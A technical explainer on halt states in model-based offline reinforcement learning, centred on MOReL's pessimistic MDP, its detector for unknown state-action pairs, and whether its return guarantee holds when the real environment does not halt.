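# Halt states in offline reinforcement learning and deployment environments that do not halt

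## What is a halt state, and why is it used in training?

A halt state is an artificial state that some reinforcement learning methods add to a learned simulation of the world. A simulated run that enters it never leaves, and collects the same reward, usually negative, at every step from then on. Halt states are used mostly in offline reinforcement learning, which learns how to act from a fixed set of recordings, with no further trials. As soon as a simulated run reaches a situation the recordings do not cover, the simulation sends it to the halt state. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020), short for model-based offline reinforcement learning, gave this construction its standard form.

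### Rewards, policies and recorded data

Reinforcement learning deals with choosing a sequence of actions to collect as much reward as possible. The problem is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the textbook definition, in which an MDP has six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function that assigns a number to each state and action, and a discount factor. In Hopper, a common benchmark, a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward. The state lists joint angles and velocities, the actions are torques at the joints, and the reward is mostly forward speed.

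A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and in current work it is usually a neural network. The discount factor, written γ and set below 1, multiplies each later step's reward once more, so that a run's total, its return, is

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The value of a policy is the average return it earns. If the reward is 1 at every step forever, the value is 1/(1−γ), or 100 when γ is 0.99. This number is often called the effective horizon, because rewards much further away than that add little to the total. The value of a state is the average return from that state onward. On average, it equals the current reward plus γ times the value of the next state. Most learning algorithms use this recursion, which is why it matters how they handle the end of an episode.

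In online reinforcement learning, the policy acts in an environment and the learner corrects its mistakes based on what happens. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner trains on a fixed dataset of transitions, collected using an earlier policy that it may know nothing about. It has no contact with the environment until the finished policy goes into use. Levine and colleagues say this is useful because trial and error is too expensive in robotics or education and endangers people in driving or healthcare.

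One way to use such a dataset is to train a network to predict the next state from the current state and action. This network serves as a model of the environment, and the policy is then trained on sequences of steps simulated in it, called rollouts. This approach makes good use of limited data. But as Angelotti, Drougard and Chanel (2020) point out in *Offline Learning for Planning*, the learned model and the real environment are different decision processes, so the best policy for one may not be the best for the other.

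### How a policy comes to exploit its model

A small example shows why the difference does more harm than ordinary prediction error. Suppose a robot has eleven possible actions. The recordings contain only one of them, which earns 1. The other ten each earn 0, but they never occur in the recordings, so the model has to estimate their rewards. Suppose its estimates have random errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The model is unbiased across the ten actions, but an optimiser picks the action with the highest estimate. The largest of the ten errors averages about 1.54 and exceeds 1 about 82% of the time. When it does, the policy gives up an action that earns 1 for one that earns nothing, while the model predicts an improvement. With a hundred untried actions, the bad choice is nearly certain.

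This effect is called model exploitation, and it can happen without anyone intending it. Optimisation selects whatever scores highest, and outside the data the highest scores are disproportionately errors. Longer rollouts make the problem worse, because each step offers new errors to select and each false prediction becomes the starting point for the next. A background passage in *RENEW* (2026) states that a policy that plans in a learned model will find the model's unreliable transitions and exploit them.

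*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines two models as exploitable if there are two policies that one model ranks strictly in one order and the other ranks strictly in the opposite order. The paper's main theorem makes this almost unavoidable. For any reasonably rich set of policies, two models are exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them ranks all the policies as equal. The theorem covers only finite sets of states and actions, and a reversed ranking can be too slight to matter, so it doesn't prove that planning in a learned model must fail.

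A second result in the same paper limits how large these reversals can be. Let δ be the model's worst error at any state and action, measured as total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the model and reality assign to the same event. With rewards between 0 and 1, no reversal can be larger than ε on both sides if 1/(1−γ) is below √(ε/δ). At γ = 0.99, this allows reversals of up to 10,000δ. No policy can be worth more than 100 at that γ, so this rough form of the bound rules nothing out once δ exceeds one per cent. The error of a model fitted to recordings may well be smaller than that where the recordings are dense, but it could be any size where there are none. Because the bound depends on the worst error, this is a fair argument for keeping the policy out of places with no recordings altogether.

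Kidambi and colleagues observed this effect when they trained policies in a learned model without any safeguard and tested them in the benchmark's physics simulator, which stands in for the real environment. In Hopper and two other walking tasks, performance rose at first but often fell after a few hundred updates, even as optimisation in the model continued. In one Hopper test, the model predicted a return of 3,656 for the unguarded policy, but its return in the simulator was 2,810. The unguarded method still did about as well as several earlier offline algorithms. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a more severe failure in a setting that is not fully offline. Its method perturbs the model's predictions to make a policy more robust, but the resulting policy performs worse than the starting one unless the method cuts off rollouts where several models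 disagree, a technique it takes from MOReL.

### MOReL step by step

MOReL first fits the model. The published version trains four neural networks on the same recordings, each to predict how the state will change over one step. The networks differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. In the main experiments, each dataset held the equivalent of one million time steps.

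The next job is to decide where to trust the model. In the theory a test called the unknown state-action detector does this. With P̂ for the learned model and P for the real environment, its definition is

$$U^{\alpha}(s,a)=\begin{cases}\text{FALSE (known)} & \text{if we can guarantee } D_{TV}\big(\hat P(\cdot|s,a),\,P(\cdot|s,a)\big)\le\alpha\\[2pt] \text{TRUE (unknown)} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

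where $D_{TV}$ is the total variation distance again and α is the error one is willing to accept. Two things in this definition are easy to miss. It sorts pairs of a state and an action, so one and the same state can have some known actions and some unknown ones. And it turns on what one can guarantee: a pair for which the model happens to be perfectly accurate still counts as unknown if nobody can show that it is.

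Nobody can compute this test in practice, since P is the very thing the recordings only sample. MOReL puts disagreement between the four networks in its place. For a given state and action, it takes the distance between the predictions of each two networks and keeps the largest:

$$\text{disc}(s,a)=\max_{i,j}\,\lVert f_i(s,a)-f_j(s,a)\rVert_2$$

Where data are plentiful, all four networks have learned the same thing, so their predictions differ little. Far from the data, each network extrapolates in its own way, and their predictions differ more. This disagreement is a proxy for the ideal detector, and it can fail in a way the ideal detector cannot, because four networks trained on the same recordings may agree on a wrong prediction.

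Then comes the threshold. MOReL computes the disagreement for every pair in the dataset, takes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ, and sets

$$\text{threshold}=\mu+\beta\sigma$$

A state-action pair counts as unknown if its disagreement exceeds a threshold, set at the dataset's mean disagreement plus β standard deviations. The tuning parameter β ranges from 0 to the value that puts the threshold at the largest disagreement in the dataset. If the mean were 0.02, the standard deviation 0.01 and the maximum 0.17, β could go up to 15, and a β of 5 would put the threshold at 0.07. With β at its maximum, every recorded pair counts as known. Setting β to 0 would make every recorded pair with above-average disagreement unknown, which discards a good deal of real experience.

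A stricter threshold can produce a worse policy. In a Hopper test that ended episodes at the threshold without a further penalty, Kidambi and colleagues got a real return of 2,082 with the threshold at a tenth of the dataset's largest disagreement, 3,596 at the largest disagreement, and 3,028 at five times that. They attributed the low return at the strictest threshold to optimisation, because the policy has trouble improving when episodes keep ending early.

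With the detector in place, MOReL builds the world in which the policy will train, the pessimistic MDP. It is the learned model plus one extra state, HALT:

$$\hat P_p(\text{HALT}\,|\,s,a)=1\quad\text{for every unknown pair, and for every action taken in HALT}$$

$$\hat P_p(s'\,|\,s,a)=\hat P(s'\,|\,s,a)\quad\text{for every known pair}$$

$$r_p(\text{HALT},a)=-\kappa,\qquad r_p(s,a)=r(s,a)\ \text{ in every ordinary state}$$

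An unknown state-action pair always leads to HALT, and HALT leads only to itself. For all other pairs, the learned model and the ordinary reward apply. The agent receives the penalty κ at every step it spends in HALT.

The MOReL paper is not quite consistent about when the penalty begins. Under the formula, a policy that takes an unknown action still receives the ordinary reward for that step, and the penalty of −κ per step starts on the next one. The sentence below the formula assigns −κ to the unknown state-action pair itself, as does the proof of the main theorem. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis that treats MOReL as the canonical method of its kind, repeats the version with the penalty only in HALT. With γ at 0.99, κ at 1 and an ordinary reward of 0.5, an unknown action is worth −98.5 on the first reading and −100 on the second, so the difference matters little in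 the theory. The experiments depart further from the formula. They end the rollout at the unknown pair with a single large negative reward instead of repeated penalties, so the size of that reward determines how heavily halting is penalized.

The last step is to optimise the policy inside the pessimistic MDP. In principle, any planning or learning method works. Kidambi and colleagues used a policy gradient method, which runs batches of rollouts in the model and adjusts the policy's parameters to favour actions that earned more than expected. The policy can start as an imitation of the policy that collected the data. In the earlier eleven-action example, all ten untried actions would now lead to HALT, so the model's predictions about them would no longer affect the choice, and the policy would learn to choose the action that really earns 1.

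The policy's updates don't use the real environment, but the experiments used it to measure progress and to set hyper-parameters, which someone with only a dataset could not do.

### Termination and truncation

Simulated episodes end for different reasons, and algorithms have to treat the endings differently. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, the paper on the most widely used software interface for such environments, define the two cases. Termination depends on the state: the robot has fallen, or the task is complete, and there is no further reward to collect. Truncation depends on the clock: the episode could have gone on, but time ran out. In the recursion for values the distinction comes down to one term. If r is the last reward and s′ the last state, the learning target is

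$$y=\begin{cases} r & \text{at a termination}\\ r+\gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{at a truncation, and at every ordinary step}\end{cases}$$

where v̂ is the current estimate of a state's value. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still follows this rule as standard practice.

Confusing a true ending with a time limit changes what the policy learns. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two states. In state A, the agent can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can never leave B, where it receives a reward of −1 at every step. If the episode truly ends after a fixed number of steps, the best plan is to stay in A and jump at the last step, before any penalty arrives. If the world continues, the same jump is worth −98 with a discount factor γ of 0.99, compared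 with 0 for staying in A.

In Hopper, they also found that a policy given the remaining time learned to make the robot throw itself forward in the final steps, which they call a "photo finish". The robot would have fallen over if the simulation had continued. When they trained with episodes of only 200 steps but still counted the value of the next state at each cut-off, the robot learned to hop for at least a million steps. Towers and colleagues give the example of a racing car whose episode terminates at the finish line, so a crash just beyond the line does not reduce its return.

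HALT is a termination with a penalty. Kidambi and colleagues describe the rollout as "truncated" in one place and speak of episode termination in another, but only "termination" fits the definitions above, because the cut depends on the state and action and the calculation leaves out everything that would have followed. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds an absorbing state with reward 0 to its model and shows that planning with this state is equivalent to dropping the next state's value at the point of entry. Replacing the 0 with −κ gives MOReL. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), by contrast, uses an uncertainty threshold only to decide where a rollout should stop, so that rollouts can run long wherever the model is reliable, and attaches no penalty to stopping.

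The phrase "the real environment does not halt" can be confusing because benchmark environments have their own terminations. According to *Learning to Locomote* (2020), Hopper, Walker2D and Ant end an episode on a natural terminal condition or at a time limit, while HalfCheetah has only the time limit. In Hopper, a fall is one such condition. The task defines these terminations, and they don't depend on which states a dataset covers. If the Hopper robot enters a posture missing from the dataset but is still upright and hopping, the episode continues.

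### The same state with the opposite sign

The split into known and unknown regions came from work on exploration, about two decades before MOReL. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) describes an online algorithm called E3, for "explicit explore or exploit". A state counts as known once the agent has tried every action there often enough for its estimates to be close to the truth. The algorithm builds a reduced MDP from the known states and redirects every transition that would leave them to a single added absorbing state, s₀.

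E3 then solves this reduced MDP twice. In one copy, s₀ gives a reward of 0, the lowest possible because rewards are never negative in this setting, so the best policy collects reward among the known states. In the other copy, s₀ gives the maximum reward and every other state gives 0, so the best policy is the one most likely to reach an unknown state. The central lemma shows that at least one of the two plans is always worth following, because either some policy in the first copy comes close to the best achievable return, or some policy has a non-negligible probability of soon reaching an unknown state. In the second case, the agent gathers data, and eventually another state becomes known.

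Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, combined the two plans into one. Their algorithm starts by marking every entry unknown. Each unknown entry gives the maximum reward and leads with certainty to a fictitious state, G₀, which gives the maximum reward forever. G₀ is a HALT state with a bonus instead of a penalty. The agent follows the best policy for this optimistic model. That policy either earns a near-optimal reward or reaches an unknown entry, and after enough visits the algorithm replaces the assumed values for that entry with measured frequencies.

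Kidambi and colleagues acknowledge both E3 and R-max as predecessors, adding that the earlier work did not use the partition to encourage pessimism. That is clearly true of R-max, but it understates what E3 does in its first copy of the MDP. That copy already gives the unknown the lowest possible payoff, and Kearns and Singh prove that a policy's return in it never exceeds the policy's return in the real MDP, which is an early form of MOReL's own guarantee. MOReL drops the second, optimistic copy, and the offline setting leaves it little choice. An online agent that enters an unknown state collects data about it, but an agent can't do this during offline training, so nothing would correct its optimism about the unknown.

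MOReL lacks both E3's second copy and its rule for acting outside the known states. In both algorithms, the absorbing state exists only in the model used for planning, so an agent that leaves the known states is still in a real state and has to act. In E3, the agent then takes the action it has tried least often from that state and records the result, which Kearns and Singh call balanced wandering. MOReL returns only the policy, without the detector or HALT. The policy is a network that outputs an action for any state it receives. In the pessimistic MDP, an unknown state-action pair always led to HALT, but in deployment the same pair leads to an ordinary physical state, where the policy has to choose again.

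## Does the halt teach avoidance or recovery?

Halting trains a policy to avoid the unknown region. It gives the policy no reason to recover, which means acting well once inside the region, usually by getting back to familiar states. Kidambi and colleagues claim only avoidance, concluding that pessimism keeps the agent from drifting to states where its predictions are poor.

A deployed policy can end up in such states without choosing to. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, list three ways this happens: the policy takes an unfamiliar action, chance produces an unfamiliar starting state or transition, or something external, such as wind or a person getting in the way, disturbs the agent. Avoidance prevents the first but can only reduce the risk from the other two, by keeping the agent where a disturbance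 is less likely to push it into such a state.

### Why all actions in an unknown state score alike

Take a state s in which every action is unknown. Whatever the policy does there, it lands in HALT on the next step. Write Q(s,a) for the value, in the pessimistic MDP, of taking action a in state s. Then

$$Q(s,a)=r_p(s,a)+\gamma\cdot\frac{-\kappa}{1-\gamma}$$

The second term is the same for every action. One action might return a robot to a familiar posture and another might make it fall, but the pessimistic MDP has no next posture in either case.

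The first term remains, and the two readings of MOReL's reward differ on it. If the unknown pair itself earns −κ, every action is worth exactly −κ/(1−γ). The actions also tie exactly in the experiments, which used a single negative reward for every action. In Hopper, this was the lowest reward in the dataset minus 50.

If the unknown pair still earns its ordinary reward, as in the formula, the policy has a reason to prefer the action with the highest reward in that single step. This doesn't teach recovery, because getting back to safety often means giving up reward now to earn more later, and the halt leaves no later steps in which to earn it. A Hopper policy trained this way would have a reason to lunge, much like the robot that threw itself forward just before its time limit.

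The tie also affects learning, because MOReL's policy gradient method favours actions that do better than the policy's average in a given state. If all the values are equal, the average update is zero, though sampling noise still moves the policy in individual batches. The policy's behaviour in s therefore comes from its starting weights and from what it learned in other states. Mao and colleagues similarly say that typical offline methods update the policy only on recorded states and leave its behaviour elsewhere uncontrolled.

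The same argument works for whole policies. Suppose two policies behave identically wherever at least one action is known, and differ only in states where none is. If both run in the pessimistic MDP with the same random draws, they pass through the same states and collect the same rewards until they enter a fully unknown state at the same step. After that, each collects −κ forever. (On the formula's reading, they can differ by one step's reward.) So they have the same value, and even perfect optimisation gives no reason to choose one over the other. A larger κ doesn't help, because it lowers both values equally.

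### An example with two states

Suppose an agent earns 1 per step in a known state K and 0 per step in an unknown state U, with γ = 0.9. In deployment, a push moves it from K to U with probability 0.05 at each step. Policies A and B behave identically in K. In U, policy A returns to K in one step, while policy B never leaves U. Policy B is plausible, since Levine and colleagues warn that an imitation policy that strays outside its training distribution will keep making mistakes and may stay outside for the rest of the trial.

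Suppose first that the learned model has no pushes, perhaps because someone made the recordings in calm conditions. The model is then wrong about K by a total variation distance of 0.05, and K can still count as known if the accepted error α is at least that large. In this model the agent never leaves K, so both policies score

$$V_{\text{train}}(K)=\frac{1}{1-0.9}=10$$

Now suppose the model does have the pushes. This is possible even though U is unknown, because the recordings may stop at the moment the agent arrives in U. They then contain U as a next state but no action taken there. Let HALT cost 1 per step forever, which is worth −10 in total. Under the formula's reading,

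$$V_{\text{train}}(U)=0+0.9\times(-10)=-9$$

$$V_{\text{train}}(K)=1+0.9\,\big[0.95\,V_{\text{train}}(K)+0.05\times(-9)\big]$$

$$V_{\text{train}}(K)=\frac{1-0.405}{1-0.855}\approx 4.10$$

These equations are the same for policies A and B. If the unknown pair itself earns −1, both policies score 3.79 instead of 4.10.

In deployment, what the policy does in U counts. For A,

$$V_A(U)=0.9\,V_A(K)$$

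$$V_A(K)=1+0.9\,\big[0.95\,V_A(K)+0.05\times 0.9\,V_A(K)\big]=\frac{1}{0.1045}\approx 9.57$$

For B, U is worth nothing, so

$$V_B(K)=1+0.9\times 0.95\,V_B(K)=\frac{1}{0.145}\approx 6.90$$

A's return is about 39% higher than B's from the same start. The gap is much wider after the push. From U, A's expected return is 8.61, while B's is 0. Training in the pessimistic MDP could produce either policy.

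Suppose the agent can also brace itself in K, which lowers its reward to 0.9 per step but makes the pushes harmless. Bracing is worth 9 both in training and in deployment. If the model includes the pushes, not bracing scores only 4.10 in training, so training favours avoidance and the policy learns to brace. Bracing is the right choice for an agent that would behave like B in U, since such an agent would earn only 6.90 without it. It is a slight mistake for an agent that would behave like A, because it would earn 9.57 without bracing. Halted training can't distinguish these cases, since they differ only in what happens in U.

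### Whether the data could show the way back

The halt may not explain all of this, because the recordings may not show how to recover. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes limited data as leaving a set of plausible environments that agree on what the recordings cover and differ beyond it. The same action can lead from U to K in one of these environments and further away from K in another.

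Kidambi and colleagues prove a limit that applies to every offline algorithm, whether it halts or not. They construct a corridor of states with three actions in each. The only reward is at the far end, so the best policy always takes the action that leads onward. The recordings cover one step forward from the first state, one step back from the second, and the reward at the far end. At γ = 0.99, the corridor is about 46 steps long, but any policy learned from these recordings alone needs at least 10,000 steps on average to get through it if the correct actions are arranged in the least favourable way.

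The corridor with arbitrarily labelled actions is a worst case, though. Physics is usually smoother, so a learned model may be roughly right for some distance past the border. Halting discards these usable predictions along with the wrong ones. If rollouts continued past the border with a reward penalty, A and B could get different scores wherever the model predicted the effects of their actions well enough.

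Li, Tang and colleagues (2021) are more optimistic in *Dealing with the Unknown*, where they say their pessimistic method helps the agent "avoid or even recover from" unfamiliar states. The method is inspired by MOReL's pessimistic MDP but has no HALT. It lowers the estimated values of unfamiliar states and raises those of recorded ones. They prove that, if this adjustment is strong enough, the average value of unfamiliar states ends up below that of recorded states.

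I don't think that proof gets as far as recovery.

 

The theorem compares states. Low values at U steer an agent in K away from it, but an agent already in U must compare actions, which requires predicting where each one leads. Li and colleagues concede that offline data contain no information about rewards at unfamiliar states, and their algorithm updates the policy only at recorded states. The values of unfamiliar states can differ, unlike under a halt, but nothing ensures that the differences favor better actions. Their policies did outperform those of methods that deal only with unfamiliar actions, but avoidance alone could explain that result.

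### Turning back at the border

Actions tie only in states where every action is unknown. MOReL's detector classifies state-action pairs, so a state near the edge of the data may still have some known actions. In that case, the penalty trains the policy to turn back toward the data.

Suppose the push moves the agent from K to an edge state E instead of U. The reward in E is also 0, but the recordings contain one action there, a step back to K. All other actions in E are unknown. In a model that has the pushes,

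$$Q(E,\text{back})=0.9\times 9.57\approx 8.61$$

$$Q(E,\text{any other})=0+0.9\times(-10)=-9$$

A single recorded action has replaced the tie with a strong preference for the step back, which now leads by more than 17 points. This policy scores 9.57 in both training and deployment.

The same holds further out, as long as a chain of known actions leads back. If the push carried the agent ten known steps away from K, with no reward on the way, the return trip would still be worth 2.70, against −9 for an unknown action. The objective therefore rewards correction from any state with a known way back, but gives no guidance in states without one. A walking robot could learn to correct every lean that the recordings cover without learning anything about a slightly steeper one.

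This makes recordings of mistakes valuable. If the policy that collected the data sometimes stumbled and regained its balance, the data show how to recover from a stumble. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) provides some indirect evidence for this. It compared datasets from expert policies with different amounts of noise added to their actions, in a maze task and a robotic hand task. Performance generally improved as the data covered more states, even though the noisier actions were worse. The paper's explanation is that broader data cover more of the states the policy meets in use. This should apply here too, although the methods it tested don't use halting.

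### Known states that rollouts seldom visit

The policy might not learn to take a known way back. An exact planner finds the best action in every known state, but a policy gradient method trains the policy only in states that its rollouts visit. If the model has no pushes, rollouts that start in K may never reach E, so the policy may never practise the step back even though it is in the recordings.

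With MOReL's settings for Hopper, training consisted of 500 updates with 50 rollouts each, or 25,000 rollouts in all. A state that one rollout in 10,000 enters would come up two or three times during training. The policy gets even less practice at turning back from the border as it gets better at keeping away from it.

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found an extreme form of this problem. Many methods start rollouts from recorded states, simulate only a few steps, and estimate each state's value from the value of the next. Some states can be reached only on the last step of a rollout. The methods use these states' values to estimate those of earlier states, but never train on actions taken from them, so they never correct the values. If such a value is too high, the policy learns to move toward that state.

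Replacing the learned model with the true dynamics also reduced every penalty for model uncertainty to zero. MOBILE, a leading method that relies on such a penalty, then performed much worse. Its score fell from 106.6 to 17.2 on one Hopper dataset and from 87.7 to 7.2 on the matching Walker2D dataset, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. In a simple two-dimensional test, supplying the correct values for the affected states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training, fixed the problem.

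MOReL's own experiments used rollouts of 400 or 500 steps, so this failure doesn't directly apply to them. A halt also guards against the overestimates, since it assigns a fixed low value to the unknown region. But the same gap in practice remains, because even a perfect model doesn't help in a state where training never compares the results of different actions.

### What a shared network carries over the border

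The argument from ties assumes that the action in each state is chosen separately. But a real policy is a single network, and the same weights produce its actions on both sides of the border. In MOReL the network is small, with two hidden layers of 32 units. A posture just outside the known region gives the network almost the same input as one just inside, so the policy will probably respond in almost the same way. If it has learned to turn back inside the border, it may well turn back from a little way outside.

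Whether the robot's habit of correcting a lean helps at larger leans depends on the task. The habit carries over well if a slightly larger lean needs a slightly larger correction, but it could cause a fall once the robot has tipped so far that it must take a step instead.

Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, studied this kind of carry-over in linear systems, where the next state is a linear function of the current state and the control. They trained controllers from a limited set of starting states. Infinitely many controllers minimize the training objective, and they can differ arbitrarily in directions that the starting states don't cover. Which one training finds depends on the states the system passes through during training. In a system that stays put unless something moves it, the trained controller applies no control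 in the uncovered directions, so the state remains where it is, as under policy B. In a system whose own motion sweeps through every direction, the controller also works from starting states not used in training, and works better with longer training runs.

Their experiments with neural networks were more encouraging. Controllers for a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadcopter coped almost perfectly with starting positions below those used in training, and the quadcopter controller also handled some that were off to the side. Razin and colleagues also produced controllers that did well from the training positions but failed from the others, so good performance in training did not guarantee success from new positions.

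Their explanation relies on experience that a halt removes. Both systems fall early in training, so training passes through the lower positions even though it never starts there. With a halt, a rollout ends when such a fall enters the unknown region. Some carry-over from the border is still possible, but these experiments are weaker evidence for it than they first appear. Experiments on humanoid robots that let training continue after a fall address the question more directly.

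*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* suggests that how a policy acts in the states it visits matters a good deal in practice. The paper took policies trained offline on six tasks, continued training them online, and measured how far their actions were from an expert's. In many tasks, the error on recorded states hardly changed, while the error on states the policies visited fell and was the better predictor of performance. The paper points out that no method can guarantee good actions in those states without wider data or assumptions about the structure of the environment.

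## Does the guarantee hold when the real environment does not halt?

The guarantee holds even though the real environment does not halt. MOReL shows that, apart from some error terms, a policy's average reward in the pessimistic MDP, where rollouts halt, is a lower bound on its average reward in the real environment, whatever the policy does after it enters the unknown region. But the bound applies only to average reward, and it can be far below what the policy actually receives.

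### The two inequalities

Write J(π, M) for the average return of a policy π in the real environment M, and J(π, M̂ₚ) for its average return in the pessimistic MDP. Rewards lie between −R_max and R_max. The theorem sets the halting penalty κ to R_max, so that each step in HALT earns the lowest reward there is (the penalties used in practice follow other rules). Theorem 1 of Kidambi and colleagues bounds the training value from above:

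$$J(\pi,\hat M_p)\;\le\; J(\pi,M)+\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,D_{TV}(\rho_0,\hat\rho_0)+\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha$$

It also bounds it from below:

$$J(\pi,\hat M_p)\;\ge\; J(\pi,M)-\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,D_{TV}(\rho_0,\hat\rho_0)-\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha-\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E\big[\gamma^{T}\big]$$

Rearranging the first inequality shows that the real value is at least the training value minus two error terms. The second inequality limits how far the training value can fall below the real value.

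If R_max is 1 and γ is 0.99, every policy's value lies between −100 and 100, a range of 200. The term with ρ₀ and ρ̂₀ covers the difference between the true and learned distributions of starting states. If they differ by 1% in total variation distance, the term is 2 points. The next term covers the model's error α in the known region, and an error of 1% makes it 198 points. This term is much larger because the model can be wrong at every step of a run, while the starting state is drawn only once.

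The last term contains the hitting time T, the number of steps the policy takes in the real environment before it first picks an unknown state-action pair. This makes γ^T equal to 1 if the policy picks such a pair immediately and 0 if it never does, since T is then infinite.

### Why the real run can continue

The proof uses a third process, intermediate between the other two, that has the true starting distribution and dynamics but sends every unknown pair to HALT.

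The first step compares this halfway process with the pessimistic MDP. Both halt in the same places and differ only in how they start and how they move through the known region. The proof runs them side by side and couples their random draws, so that they stay in the same state as often as possible. Two distributions within total variation distance α of each other can be made to agree with probability at least 1−α. After t steps, the two runs are therefore still together with probability at least (1−α)^t, if they started together. Once they separate, their rewards can differ by at most 2R_max per step, so the model's error changes the value by at most

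$$\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\big(1-(1-\alpha)^{t}\big)\cdot 2R_{\max}\;\le\;\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha$$

A mismatch at the start adds the other error term.

The second step compares the halfway process with the real environment. The two are identical until step T, when the policy first picks an unknown pair. From then on, the halted run receives −R_max at every step, for a total discounted reward of −R_max/(1−γ). The real run receives at least −R_max at every step, so its value from step T is at least as high, and the lower bound holds even though the real environment doesn't halt. The real run's value from step T is also at most R_max/(1−γ), so the two values differ by at most 2R_max/(1−γ) at step T, or 2γ^T R_max/(1−γ) when discounted to the start.

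In the example with states K and U, policies A and B earned 9.57 and 6.90 in deployment, both above their shared training value of 4.10.

The argument is older than MOReL. In *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019) used emergency stops to speed up training in the environment itself, with no learned model. Their episodes end without further reward when the agent leaves a set of states that an expert visits. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, earning nothing more is the worst outcome, so every policy earns at least as much in the full environment as with the stops. They also show that if episodes last H steps and the expert's probabilities of visiting each state outside that set add up to ξ, the best policy trained with stops earns at most ξH less than the expert.

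*Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (Yin and Wang, 2021) gives a version of the guarantee for offline learning with fixed-length episodes and rewards between 0 and 1. The reward in its absorbing state is 0. A policy's value in the real environment is at least its value in the model with the absorbing state, and the difference is at most the average number of steps that runs in that model spend in the absorbing state.

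### How low the floor can be

With a perfect model, a policy that earns 1 at every step until it enters the unknown region after exactly 100 steps has a training value of 26.8, which is 63.4 for the first 100 steps minus 36.6 for the time in HALT. Its real value is also 26.8 if it earns −1 at every step after entry, but 100 if it keeps earning 1. In the Latter case, the real value exceeds the training value by 73 points. This gap is the hitting-time term, and it is more than a third of the range of possible values.

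The term can be larger if the policy enters at random times. With a 1% chance of entering at each step, the policy still takes about 100 steps to enter on average, but the term rises to about 100 points because early entries are discounted less.

Yin and Wang object that some bounds for poorly covered data, such as MOReL's Theorem 1, can exceed the largest possible loss. The objection applies to the theorem's model-error term, which passes the range of 200 once α is slightly above 1%. (The sum in the proof is tighter than the final formula. At an α of 1%, it comes to 99.5 points instead of 198.) The objection also applies to a coarser bound that Kidambi and colleagues give for comparison with earlier work, which replaces the hitting time with the discounted share of time that the policy spends on unknown pairs. It does not apply to the hitting-time term, which never exceeds 200 because γ^T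 never exceeds 1. For a policy that enters unknown pairs after 100 steps and stays there, the coarser bound allows a gap of 7,320 points, while the hitting-time term allows 73.

The benchmark results were much better than these worst cases. Kidambi and colleagues plotted the returns in the pessimistic MDP and the simulator during training on recordings from a partly trained policy. The two returns stayed close, and the pessimistic MDP's return never exceeded the simulator's by much. This is good evidence that halting kept the policy from exploiting the model in those tasks. The results don't test the theorem's terms, because nobody measured α and the experiments used a different penalty.

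### Value and conduct

The theorem bounds an average of discounted rewards. It doesn't restrict what the policy does in the unknown region, because the proof assigns the worst possible reward to that part of the run and requires only that this reward be no lower than HALT's.

Ainsworth and colleagues write that any policy trained with stops is "portable to the full environment". This is right about return, but it implies little about behaviour, as their experiment with HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, shows. Without stops, many policies got stuck in poor habits such as flipping the cheetah over and scooting along. Stops removed those states from training, and the resulting policies ran better. But a policy trained this way was not trained to move while upside down. If something flips the cheetah in deployment, the lower bound on return still holds, but the cheetah may stay on its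 back, kicking without moving forward.

The lower bound also covers only what the reward function measures. A walking robot rewarded only for forward speed earns zero reward whether it is lying on an empty floor or on a person. HALT earns no more reward than either outcome, which is all the proof requires.

Discounting gives late failures little weight. Suppose a policy enters the unknown region after 1,000 steps and earns −1 per step forever afterwards, when it could have gone on earning 1. At γ = 0.99, this lowers the policy's value at the start by less than 0.01, even though a robot that picks 50 actions a second would reach the failure in 20 seconds.

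A policy's value is an average over runs, so it can be high even if a few runs end in disaster. For example, the value is 90 if every run earns 90, but also if 95% of runs earn 100 and 5% earn −100.

A high training value is still some evidence that the policy avoids the unknown region. Suppose γ = 0.99, rewards are at most 1 before entry and −1 per step in HALT, and T is the step at which the policy enters the region. A policy can then reach a value of 90 only if the average of γ^T is at most 0.05, which means its chance of entering in the first 100 steps is at most about 14%. This bound holds in deployment if the model is accurate and the environment hasn't changed, but it doesn't cover how the policy behaves after it enters the region.

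### A correct detector and an unchanged environment

The α in the theorem is the largest model error over all pairs that count as known. If the detector accepts even one pair where the model is badly wrong, α can be close to 1, which makes the bound vacuous. Such a pair would do little harm if the policy rarely visited it, but if the model overestimates the pair's value, model exploitation makes the policy more likely to visit it.

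MOReL's practical detector checks only whether four networks roughly agree, so it does not guarantee any particular α. Angelotti and colleagues also stress that the bound's usefulness in practice depends on good estimates of the model's error and the other terms.

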